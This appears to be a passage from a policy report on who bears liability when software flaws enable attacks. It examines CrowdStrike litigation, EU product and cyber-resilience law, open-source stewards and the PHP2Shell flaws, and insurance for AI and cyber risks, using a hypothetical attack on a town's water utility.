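The best-known recent test of these protections arose from an accident. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company should owe less than $10 million (Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). CrowdStrike relies on a 2022 contract that limits its liability and excludes indirect losses (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*).

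Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case. She rejected Delta's argument against applying the economic loss rule, reasoning that two sophisticated companies could have written their contract to avoid it (Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). But she let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer (KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

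Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care. This is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. No court has decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

CrowdStrike's accounts partly support the industry's claim that the market punishes failure. The company recorded about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters up to the end of April 2026. But its annual report, under *Commitments and Contingencies*, describes the settlements it offered customers as immaterial and fully covered by insurance. CrowdStrike also gave customers "commitment packages". A seller can therefore lose a great deal of money on a failure without compensating the people it harmed.

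Passengers stranded by the outage had no contract with CrowdStrike, just as the town's residents have no contract with the company that sells their utility its software. The passengers sued over missed work, stress and physical injuries. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed their claims because a federal law that deregulated airlines overrides them. Judge Robert Pitman reasoned that such liability would lead security companies to change their services for airlines and probably charge them more (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*). The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in a one-word ruling. In June 2026 the passengers asked the full appeals court to review the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

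The airline law does not apply to water, so it would not be an obstacle for the town's residents. The licence does not bind them either, and they lost more than money. They could sue the seller for negligence, or for a defective product if the court treated software as a product.

The utility is in a worse position. The economic loss rule generally allows claims for damage to property other than the product itself, such as the pumps, but the licence may cap those claims too. If the utility paid $60,000 a year and the cap were one year's fees, it could recover only $60,000 of its $10 million loss unless it proved gross negligence. Gross negligence would be hard to prove if the seller had issued a patch 20 days before the attack.

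### The American argument over a standard of care

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts, to rethink American cybersecurity. The Record reports that the government has adopted roughly 80 per cent of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not its proposal to make software companies liable for major failures. President Biden took up the idea in his 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, promising to "shift liability onto those entities that fail to take reasonable precautions" and proposing legislation to stop sellers with market power from disclaiming all liability.

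Officials then had to define reasonable precautions. Legal experts urged the White House to let victims sue in tort, so that juries would judge software as they judge other products. Officials leaned towards having a regulator set at least the standard of care. They expected to finish consulting by the end of March 2025, but Biden left office before then.

Much of the dispute concerns safe harbors, which would protect sellers that met a stated standard. The designs would treat the town's seller differently.

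| Design | What earns protection | The town's seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solarium Commission's proposal | Patching known flaws | Protected, if it issued the patch promptly |
| Existing government attestation | Declaring that the company follows secure development practices | Protected if the declaration was true, whatever flaws remained |
| Deadline for best practices | Adopting, by a set date, techniques that eliminate whole categories of flaw | Protected if it had adopted the techniques by then |

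Dempsey objects to the Solarium design because it would excuse undiscovered flaws that ordinary good practice would have prevented. He also criticizes the attestation that companies selling software to the federal government must sign. It covers how they develop software, not the finished product, and some of its terms are loose. For example, companies promise to encrypt sensitive data in their development systems "to the extent practicable".

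Like the proposed shields for AI developers, a safe harbor attracts only companies that would otherwise face claims, so Congress would first have to limit software sellers' liability disclaimers.

In February 2025 Dempsey put the case for liability to the new Trump administration. He argued that insecure American software undermined the government's effort to keep Chinese equipment out of telephone networks, wasted public money, and rewarded companies that had stopped innovating in security. Instead of waiting for Congress, he suggested starting with two kinds of buyer:

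- **Regulated infrastructure.** After a transition period, pipeline and railway operators could not buy new products with common flaws that available techniques would prevent. Regulators of power and telecommunications could consider similar rules.
- **The federal government.** Suppliers would attest that their products had no default passwords, no flaws that attackers were already known to exploit, and none of several other listed weaknesses. A supplier would be liable if its product had a common weakness that it could have avoided.

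The purchasing rules would protect operators too small to bargain, since a seller that fixed a product for large regulated buyers would probably sell the same version to everyone. But Dempsey's proposal for infrastructure starts with pipelines and railways, not water utilities, so the town would benefit only if its seller also had customers in a regulated industry or the federal government.

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March, promises to "address liability" but does not say whose liability or whether it would increase. The phrase appears between promises to reduce compliance burdens and to align regulators with industry, which suggests less liability for companies, if anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) calls this part of the strategy one of its clearest departures from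 Biden's. It also notes that the new strategy dropped a proposal to make cloud companies check who their customers are. The strategy names water utilities among the services to protect but gives their software suppliers no new duties.

Administration officials want AI laboratories to be liable for harm under existing law, yet that law shields most of the companies whose flawed products AI models attack.

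### What the European Union enacted

The European Union has passed one law that sets security requirements for digital products and another that lets injured people claim compensation. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws during a support period, usually at least five years. They must also check the components they build in, including open-source libraries. Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

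Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and tell affected users. The duty covers products already on the market. If the flaw in the remote-access product had already led to an attack elsewhere, a European utility should have heard about it, and a 20-day wait would have been much harder to defend.

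The other duties apply from 11 December 2027 and cover products sold before then only if the manufacturer later makes a substantial change. Most of the systems that run European water supplies will therefore be exempt from the design rules for years.

Fines under the act go to the state, so victims will rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law on defective products. The new directive lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. It covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

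Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could later help a victim prove a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

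Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is also not reduced when someone else's act contributes to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a third party exploiting a vulnerability. A European seller could not argue, as an American one might, that the attacker's crime relieves it of responsibility. It also could not rely on its licence, because no contract can limit its liability to an injured person.

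The seller's best remaining argument is that the utility failed to install the patch. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the product's owner did not install it. The residents would answer that their claim concerns a flaw already in the product when the utility bought it, not a missing update. They could add that a court may reduce an award because of the fault of the injured person or someone that person is responsible for, and residents are not responsible for how a utility maintains its pumps. The residents have the stronger argument, but no court has interpreted these provisions yet.

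The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, not companies or public bodies. They can recover for death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, but not for purely financial loss.

| Loss in the town | American law | The EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents' injuries and homes, $5 million | Recoverable if the seller was careless, or perhaps if the product was defective | Recoverable without proof of carelessness |
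| The utility's equipment, $10 million | Recoverable in principle, but the licence may cap it | Not covered |
| Businesses' lost income, $35 million | Probably not recoverable | Not covered |

The utility and the businesses could still try other claims under national law. The directive would make the seller pay a tenth of the total, which may be too little to change its behaviour. In the earlier example, a $2 million repair would have prevented a 1-in-5 chance of a $50 million attack. If the seller expects to pay only the residents' $5 million, its expected liability is $1 million, and it would skip the repair unless it feared a fine or lost sales.

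The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, so neither it nor the 1985 law it replaces covered products first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. People harmed by older products must rely on the 1985 law, which does not mention software. A remote-access product that a utility bought in 2022 would come under that law, unless a later update changed the product so substantially that it counted as new.

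EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. They may not give more or less protection than it does, except on some points, such as compensation for pain and suffering. If a country is late, its residents cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would have to use the old national rules, and might have a claim against the state for the delay.

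### When paying for losses makes sellers invest

One reason to make software sellers liable is to compensate victims. Whether liability would also make software safer depends on how attackers get in. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) presents an economic model in which a seller sets a price and users decide whether to buy the product and install its patches. Users who don't install patches also put other users at risk. The paper uses the model to compare three policies: making the seller pay users' losses, making the seller pay users' patching costs, and having the government set a minimum security standard.

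In the model, making the seller pay for losses does not help when zero-day attacks are unlikely, because attackers then mostly exploit flaws that users could have patched, and users who expect compensation have less reason to patch. A government standard can work better in that case. When zero-day attacks are likely enough, liability for losses can increase both the seller's investment in security and the overall benefit to society. Having the seller pay part of the patching costs works better still, as long as those costs are not too large.

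The utility had 20 days to install the patch before the attack on the town, so this was not a zero-day attack. The model therefore gives little support for making the seller pay for the utility's pumps. It is not a reason to deny the residents compensation, because in the model losses fall on people who can choose to patch, and the residents cannot.

The model's results depend most on how likely attacks are to arrive before users can respond. AI could raise that likelihood by helping attackers find unreported flaws or exploit a flaw within hours of its patch being released. Liability for losses would then be a better policy than it was in 2011.

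Sharing the cost of patches might also have persuaded the town's utility to install its patch. The utility had no financial reason to spend $40,000 on installation when it expected to lose only $30,000 by waiting. If the seller had paid half, the utility would have expected to save $10,000 by installing the patch. Sellers could cover their share without paying cash, for example by sending a technician or testing the patch on the customer's type of pump.

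### AI audits and reasonable testing

A seller can use the same kind of model as the attacker to look for flaws before releasing its product, which should raise the standard of care in negligence law. Suppose an expert review of the remote-access product would cost $3 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, a careful seller could skip it. If a model can do much the same review for $200,000, including the engineers' time to check its findings, skipping it would be negligent. As with the tugboats' radios, the seller could not defend itself by showing that competitors skip such reviews.

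The change will be slower for some sellers than for others. An automated review can produce many false alarms, and a small company may have nobody who can tell them apart from serious flaws. Fixing the flaws the review finds may cost far more than the review itself. Courts should consider the cost of the whole process, not just the price of running the model.

An audit also creates a list of flaws that the seller knew about. If the seller leaves one unfixed and an attacker uses it, the list will be the victim's best evidence. A safe harbor for sellers that patch known flaws further discourages audits, because a seller that never looks for flaws has fewer to fix. A better design would protect only sellers that audit their code and fix serious findings within a set time.

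Under the EU's directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive's preamble defines that knowledge as the most advanced accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. A small seller therefore could not excuse itself by saying it had no security researchers if a widely available model would have found the flaw. It would have a better argument if only a few selected organisations could use that model.

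The defence also depends on when knowledge is assessed. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it remained within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Victims will argue that a seller loses the defence once a newer model could have found the flaw, while sellers will argue that "or" lets them choose the earlier date. If the victims are right, sellers will have to keep re-examining old products as models improve.

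### What infrastructure operators must do

The utility was the last party that could have prevented the attack. In the European Union, its duties would come from the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), which covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and other essential services. Operators must take security measures in proportion to their risks, size and costs, including measures for handling vulnerabilities and choosing suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures, and countries must be able to hold them liable for breaches of these duties. The directive mostly covers organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so a small town's utility may fall outside it. It sets no deadline for installing patches, though its preamble says operators should have procedures for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities.

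American patching deadlines vary by sector. Operators of the more important parts of the electricity grid must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks, by default, to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. A 20-day delay that complies with the electricity rule could therefore breach the federal one.

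Water utilities have no such deadline. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency plan. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, an appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it. Without a rule to apply, an American jury would have to decide whether 20 days was too long.

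The utility would have a good reason to wait, because a faulty patch can also stop the pumps. An untested CrowdStrike update that reached every customer at once caused widespread outages. But the utility could have disconnected the remote-access product from the internet while it tested the patch and sent staff to operate the pumps in person. Suppose that would have cost $500 a day, or $10,000 for 20 days. If waiting added a 1-in-2,000 chance of the attack, the expected harm would be $25,000. On those figures, it was reasonable to delay the $40,000 patch but careless to leave the system connected.

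### Why suing the utility may recover little

American law often protects utilities from their customers' claims. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), New York's highest court held that a water company was not liable to the owner of a warehouse that burned down because the hydrants lacked pressure. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that any other rule would expose the company to an almost unlimited number of claims. Many utilities also operate under approved terms of service that excuse them from liability for ordinary carelessness. After New York's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain recovered its losses from its electricity company in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), but only because the jury found gross negligence.

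That case suggests that the businesses that lost $35 million could sue the utility. They are its customers, whereas they have no direct relationship with the model developer or the software seller. They would probably have to prove gross negligence, and a utility that was testing a patch took at least some care. If the town owns the utility, state law may also cap the damages or give the utility immunity for decisions about how to spend its budget.

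Tight budgets are common across the industry. The EPA says that more than 97 per cent of the country's roughly 150,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people. In 2024 it reported that over 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law, and that some had not changed default passwords. Negligence law does not usually lower the standard of care because a defendant is short of money, but holding a utility liable does not help it hire staff it has never been able to hire.

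The residents would also pay much of any award themselves. Suppose the town has 4,000 households and its utility has no insurance. If a court ordered the utility to pay the injured residents' full $5 million, it would have to raise an average of $1,250 from each household, including the injured residents' own. A family whose home was ruined would still benefit, because its neighbours would share the cost. But the manager who decided to leave the system connected would pay no more than anyone else in the town.

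## Open-source maintainers and stewards

The flaw was in a library that a maintainer wrote and published for free. The company that sold the town's utility its remote-access product had built the library into that product. Nobody sold the library itself, so a victim who traces the attack back to the faulty code may find only a volunteer.

A typical open-source licence lets anyone use, change and resell the code. A company can charge a utility $60,000 a year for a product built partly from an open-source library without paying or telling the maintainer. The maintainer may have written the library for an online shop and not know that it now helps run pumps.

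The licence's warranty disclaimer does not bind the town's residents, who never accepted it. Under American law they could sue the maintainer for negligence, but probably not under product liability, which covers only commercial distributors. They would have to persuade a court that someone who gives code away owes a duty of care to everyone affected by products that others build from it.

### The case against suing maintainers

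A lawsuit against the maintainer would recover little money. If the maintainer had $150,000 in savings, taking all of it would cover 3 per cent of the residents' $5 million in losses.

The threat of a lawsuit would also give maintainers a strong reason to stop. Ramakrishnan worries that model developers would pay for all the harm from their models while collecting only part of the benefit, and volunteer maintainers collect none of the benefit from their work. A company that earns $1 million a year from a product can absorb an expected liability of $500 a year, but a volunteer would lose $500 a year by continuing to maintain a library.

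If the maintainer stopped, copies of the library would stay in every product that uses it and nobody would fix the next flaw, so liability could leave the town less safe. In 2023, while the EU was debating its Cyber Resilience Act, the Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports the programming language, warned that the draft could make it liable for products that contained its code but earned it nothing.

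Maintainers also have little control over the harm. The seller chose to put the library into a product that operates pumps, and the utility chose to connect that product to the internet. The same flaw in a photo album app might have harmed nobody. Under Calabresi's test, the seller is the better defendant because it knows what the product is for, can test the library inside it and has revenue to pay for the testing.

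These arguments are weaker for organisations. Some widely used projects have a foundation with staff and sponsors, and thousands of businesses rely on it to make sure that reports of flaws are dealt with. A foundation can arrange for someone to read these reports every day, which a lone volunteer can't promise to do. Requiring a foundation to publish a contact address and a procedure for handling reports would cost it little, so it would be unlikely to close in response.

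### Who counts as a steward

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places its heaviest duties on manufacturers, lighter ones on open-source stewards and none on individuals who give their code away.

Article 3 defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. The definition excludes individual volunteers. According to the preamble, support includes hosting code, running the platform developers work on and steering development. Some companies qualify, as do foundations.

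If companies that build code into paid products regularly contribute to it or help fund it, that is one sign that the code is intended for commercial activities. A sponsor's money can therefore help bring a foundation under the steward rules, but it does not by itself make the foundation a manufacturer.

An organisation can be the steward of one project and the manufacturer of another, and its status can change, according to the guide for stewards from OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group that works on open-source security. Many projects have no steward. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act.

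### When free code counts as commercial

A foundation that counts as a manufacturer faces the full duties and large fines of the EU Cyber Resilience Act. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on when this applies. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, responsibility for open-source software lies with whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development and releases.

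| How the publisher supplies the software | Treatment under the guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Charges for it | Manufacturer |
| Uses it to make money from other products or services | Can count as a manufacturer |
| Requires personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability | Can count as a manufacturer |
| Offers a free version alongside a paid one | For the free version, a company has steward duties and an individual has none |
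| Gives it away and sells optional support or training | Not commercial for that reason alone |
| Gives it away and has a donation link | Not commercial for that reason alone, even if donations exceed costs |
| Makes donations a condition of access in practice | Can count as a manufacturer |

The guidance is more lenient than the act's preamble on support and donations. Under the preamble, charging more than cost for technical support or accepting donations that exceed the cost of the software may be a sign of commercial activity. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could take the stricter view. Non-profit foundations have some extra protection, because the preamble treats their development work as non-commercial if they spend all earnings after costs on non-profit aims.

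### What stewards must do

Article 24 requires a steward to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of flaws. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market and show them the policy if they give reasons for asking.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source steward must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and warn users about them. Article 24 does not mention manufacturers' 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, so it is unclear whether stewards must meet them.

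Stewards must start reporting on 11 December 2027, though accounts differ on the date. Article 71 makes the act apply from that day but brings Article 14, which contains the reporting duties, forward to 11 September 2026. The preamble also gives the September date for reporting, without mentioning stewards. But Article 14 addresses manufacturers, and stewards have to report only because Article 24 extends parts of it to them. Article 71 does not bring Article 24 forward.

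Authorities can order a steward that breaks these rules to correct the problem, but Article 64 exempts stewards from administrative fines for any infringement. The preamble says that countries should not impose other financial penalties on them.

Most of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer that builds free code into its product. It must check the components it uses, for instance whether a library gets regular security updates or has known flaws. If it finds a flaw, it must fix it in its own product and tell the maintainer, and it should share the fix where appropriate. Under the guidance, the manufacturer is not responsible for the library's own compliance, but its finished product, including the library, must comply.

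Article 25 would make those checks easier by letting the Commission create voluntary programmes to assess whether open-source software meets the act's security requirements. Manufacturers, users and public authorities could start an assessment and pay for it, so the maintainer would not have to pay.

### The exclusion from product liability

The EU's 2024 product liability directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, if a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, a victim can hold the manufacturer liable for a defect in the free component, but not the person who gave it away.

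The Commission's guidance interprets only the Cyber Resilience Act, so the directive could draw the line between commercial and non-commercial software differently. The directive's preamble mentions software supplied for a price or for personal data, but not donations or paid support. A foundation that gives its code away would probably count as non-commercial under both laws, so it would have a steward's duties under the act and no liability under the directive. Claimants could still sue it for negligence in national courts, because the directive leaves ordinary negligence law in place.

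### PHP2Shell

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run code on a server under certain conditions.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays people to work on the PHP language, describes a delayed security fix in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer working for the foundation saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing software, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody then knew of a way to exploit the flaw. The team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation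 called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process as well as a lack of resources.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm running an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the language. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. The claim is fair for the working exploit, but a human developer had noticed the underlying weakness two years earlier.

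The PHP project planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online two days earlier, and the team released the fixes within 23 hours. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. That was three days before the numbers spread, so the leak may not have been the attackers' only source.

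Accounts of the damage conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began soon after the release. By 30 October, however, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) said that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, had seen evidence of successful attacks on decoy servers but none of real breaches. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with those accounts. Attackers probably tried widely and mostly failed. Sanabria credits luck as well as patching, because the flaws were hard to exploit and the firms with working exploits did not publish them.

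The foundation would probably count as PHP's steward once Article 24 applies, but the article might not have shortened the delay. PHP already had a security team and a procedure for reports. Its problem was that nobody could settle a disagreement between developers. Article 24 also sets no deadline for fixing a flaw. The Commission could recommend that a steward's policy name who decides when developers disagree. The foundation reports that the security team has started moving towards majority decisions.

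A threat of damages might have lengthened the delay. In 2024 the team was choosing between leaving a flaw that nobody could exploit and releasing a fix that might break a large part of the web. Liability for a bad fix would have made the team more afraid to release one, while liability for leaving the flaw open would have encouraged it to act.

PHP2Shell also showed why manufacturers need to know what is in their products. According to Sanabria, PHP runs inside routers, storage devices and other equipment. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP. A water utility could easily own such a device without knowing it contains PHP. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a list of their products' main components, but it does not require them to give that list to customers.

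### More reports than maintainers can handle

The same tools that found PHP2Shell also produce reports that waste maintainers' time. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that AI has made security reports much easier to write and that PHP now receives far more of them. Between 1 July and 14 October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe vulnerabilities. That is about seven closed reports for every published vulnerability. Daubois does not say how many of these reports came from AI.

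Ruling out a report of a crash that nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. If each of the 106 reports took three hours, they would have taken one person eight weeks of full-time work in a 15-week period. The team uses AI to check and sort reports, but a person still decides every case, and a backlog remains.

PHP is better off than most projects because it has a foundation and access to restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has only one full-time employee. The foundation also pays contractors. It used grant money to add a developer for a short period to deal with the influx, according to *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026).

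These numbers weaken the case for holding maintainers liable for slow fixes. If a legal deadline started when a report arrived, anyone with an AI model could send reports and put a volunteer at legal risk with almost no effort.

Many companies that would have to fill the gap are not ready. Robinson (2026), in *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance*, summarises a survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation's research arm in which 66 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with the act, up from 62 per cent in 2025. The figure was nearly 72 per cent in the United States and Canada. Among manufacturers, 51 per cent passively relied on open-source projects for security fixes. That is risky under the act, because a manufacturer must deal with a flaw in its product even if the maintainer never does.

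### Whether users should pay for free code

PHP's maintainers want the businesses that depend on their work to help pay for it. The PHP Foundation relies on sponsors and grants, including one from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funded the 2024 audit. PHP Architect's podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* credits the foundation's funding with preparing PHP for the emergency.

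Voluntary payment has a free-rider problem. Suppose 40 companies build the town's library into their products, and $120,000 a year would pay for a part-time maintainer who would reduce each company's expected losses by $10,000 a year. Together they would save $400,000 a year, so the maintainer is worth paying for. But no company would spend $120,000 to save $10,000, and each would prefer that the other 39 pay.

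If the sellers pay for none of the harm, they would not gain the $10,000. Making sellers liable helps because a $3,000 share of the cost becomes worthwhile if the others also contribute. Companies could still leave each other to pay, though one large seller with more than $120,000 at stake might pay the whole amount.

Robinson argues that contributing to shared code is also cheaper than maintaining private modified copies, which the survey found costs organisations an average of $258,000 in labour for each release. The survey also found that projects supported by more organisations tended to be more secure, but successful projects may attract more supporters. OpenSSF has an interest in the conclusion, since it exists to promote investment in open-source security.

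Making every user pay would be a mistake. A charity or small utility that runs free software earns nothing from selling it, and charging them would defeat much of the purpose of open-source code. Companies that sell products containing the code have revenue and can spread the cost among their customers. But money would not have solved all of PHP's problems, because the foundation partly blamed its two-year delay on how the team made decisions.

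### The town's library

If the attack happened in the EU under the new rules, the outcome for whoever maintains the library would depend on how they supply it.

| Who looks after the library | Cyber Resilience Act | Product liability directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A volunteer who gives it away | No duties | Excluded |
| A foundation that gives it away | Steward duties, no fines | Excluded |
| A company that sells it | Manufacturer duties and fines | Liable if the library was defective |

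In every row, the residents could claim their $5 million from the seller of the remote-access product. Under the directive, a seller that used a volunteer's library could not pass that cost on to the volunteer. The seller therefore has a reason to check the library before using it, or to help pay for its upkeep.

In an American court, the maintainer's best defence would be the timing of the fix. Suppose the maintainer repaired the library 50 days before the attack, and the seller took 30 days to ship the repair in its product. During those 30 days the repair was public, so an attacker could have learned about the flaw while the utility had nothing to install. If the utility normally tests and installs patches within 35 days, it would have been safe if the seller had shipped the repair immediately. The residents would then have a good negligence claim against the seller, even though it issued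 its patch 20 days before the attack, and a very weak one against the maintainer.

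## Regulation, insurance and public compensation in place of liability

Under most of the liability rules, the town's businesses recover none of their $35 million in losses, and the residents may wait years for a judgment. Supporters of liability can reply that the threat of lawsuits at least makes companies more careful. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, doubt that it would have this effect for many AI risks. They want governments to concentrate on reporting, testing and audits instead.

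### Lessons from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) starts from the fact that companies insure themselves against lawsuits. If the law makes AI companies liable for more harm, they will buy more insurance, and their insurers will decide which precautions to demand and reward. The effect of liability on safety therefore depends on how well insurers do this.

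Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. It grew out of a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Lawsuits followed, and companies insured against them. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that the market grew but did little to strengthen companies' security.

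Insurers did not know how often attacks happened or what they cost, because companies rarely had to report them unless personal data was involved. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. AI makes the lack of data worse, because a victim may never learn that the attacker used a model.

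Insurers also struggled to judge how secure a customer was. Most relied on questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses a second login step while leaving some old accounts without one. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could switch to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

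The town's deployer could remove a 1-in-200 yearly chance of the attack by spending $50,000 a year on checking customers and restricting its agent. If it were insured for the full $15 million of injuries and physical damage, these precautions would save its insurer $75,000 a year in expected claims. An insurer that could verify the precautions could cut the premium by $60,000 a year, and the deployer would then take them. If the insurer based the premium only on revenue, the precautions would cost the deployer $50,000 a year and save it nothing. A company too poor to pay for the harm it causes already has a weak incentive to prevent it. Insurance priced on risk would correct this, but insurance priced on revenue would weaken the incentive further.

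Even insurers that wanted to reward good security did not know which safeguards worked best. Their claims files were often unhelpful, because the lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes kept the findings out of the record in case a claimant obtained them. For Schwarcz and Wolff, the most worrying precedent is that insurers learned to reduce their customers' legal exposure without doing much to reduce the number of attacks.

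The last difficulty is that one failure can hit thousands of customers at once. Insurers usually spread risk across regions and industries, but companies everywhere depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so cyber insurers limited how much cover they sold. The market for AI models is just as concentrated.

The argument is stronger for small deployers, software sellers and utilities, which can insure most of what they might owe, than for the largest model developers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study, cites reports that OpenAI could get only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A developer that must pay most of a large judgment itself still has a reason to prevent the harm, even if insurers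 price its policy badly.

### The reply from companies selling AI insurance

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026) responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents that pass its safety standard. He did the underlying research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it, but the company would profit if policymakers accepted his conclusion.

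Trout agrees that insurers often fail as private regulators, but argues that cyber insurers have begun to improve. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require certain controls, including a second login step. He also argues that crude pricing does some good, because a premium based on size rises as a company deploys more AI. This discourages excessive activity even if it does not reward care. The argument is close to Shavell's for strict liability, except that the company pays in advance.

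Insurers can sometimes price a risk that has no record of past losses. In the early years of nuclear power, they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one every 20,000 years. AI is easier to study in one respect, because an insurer can pay testers to attack a model before covering it.

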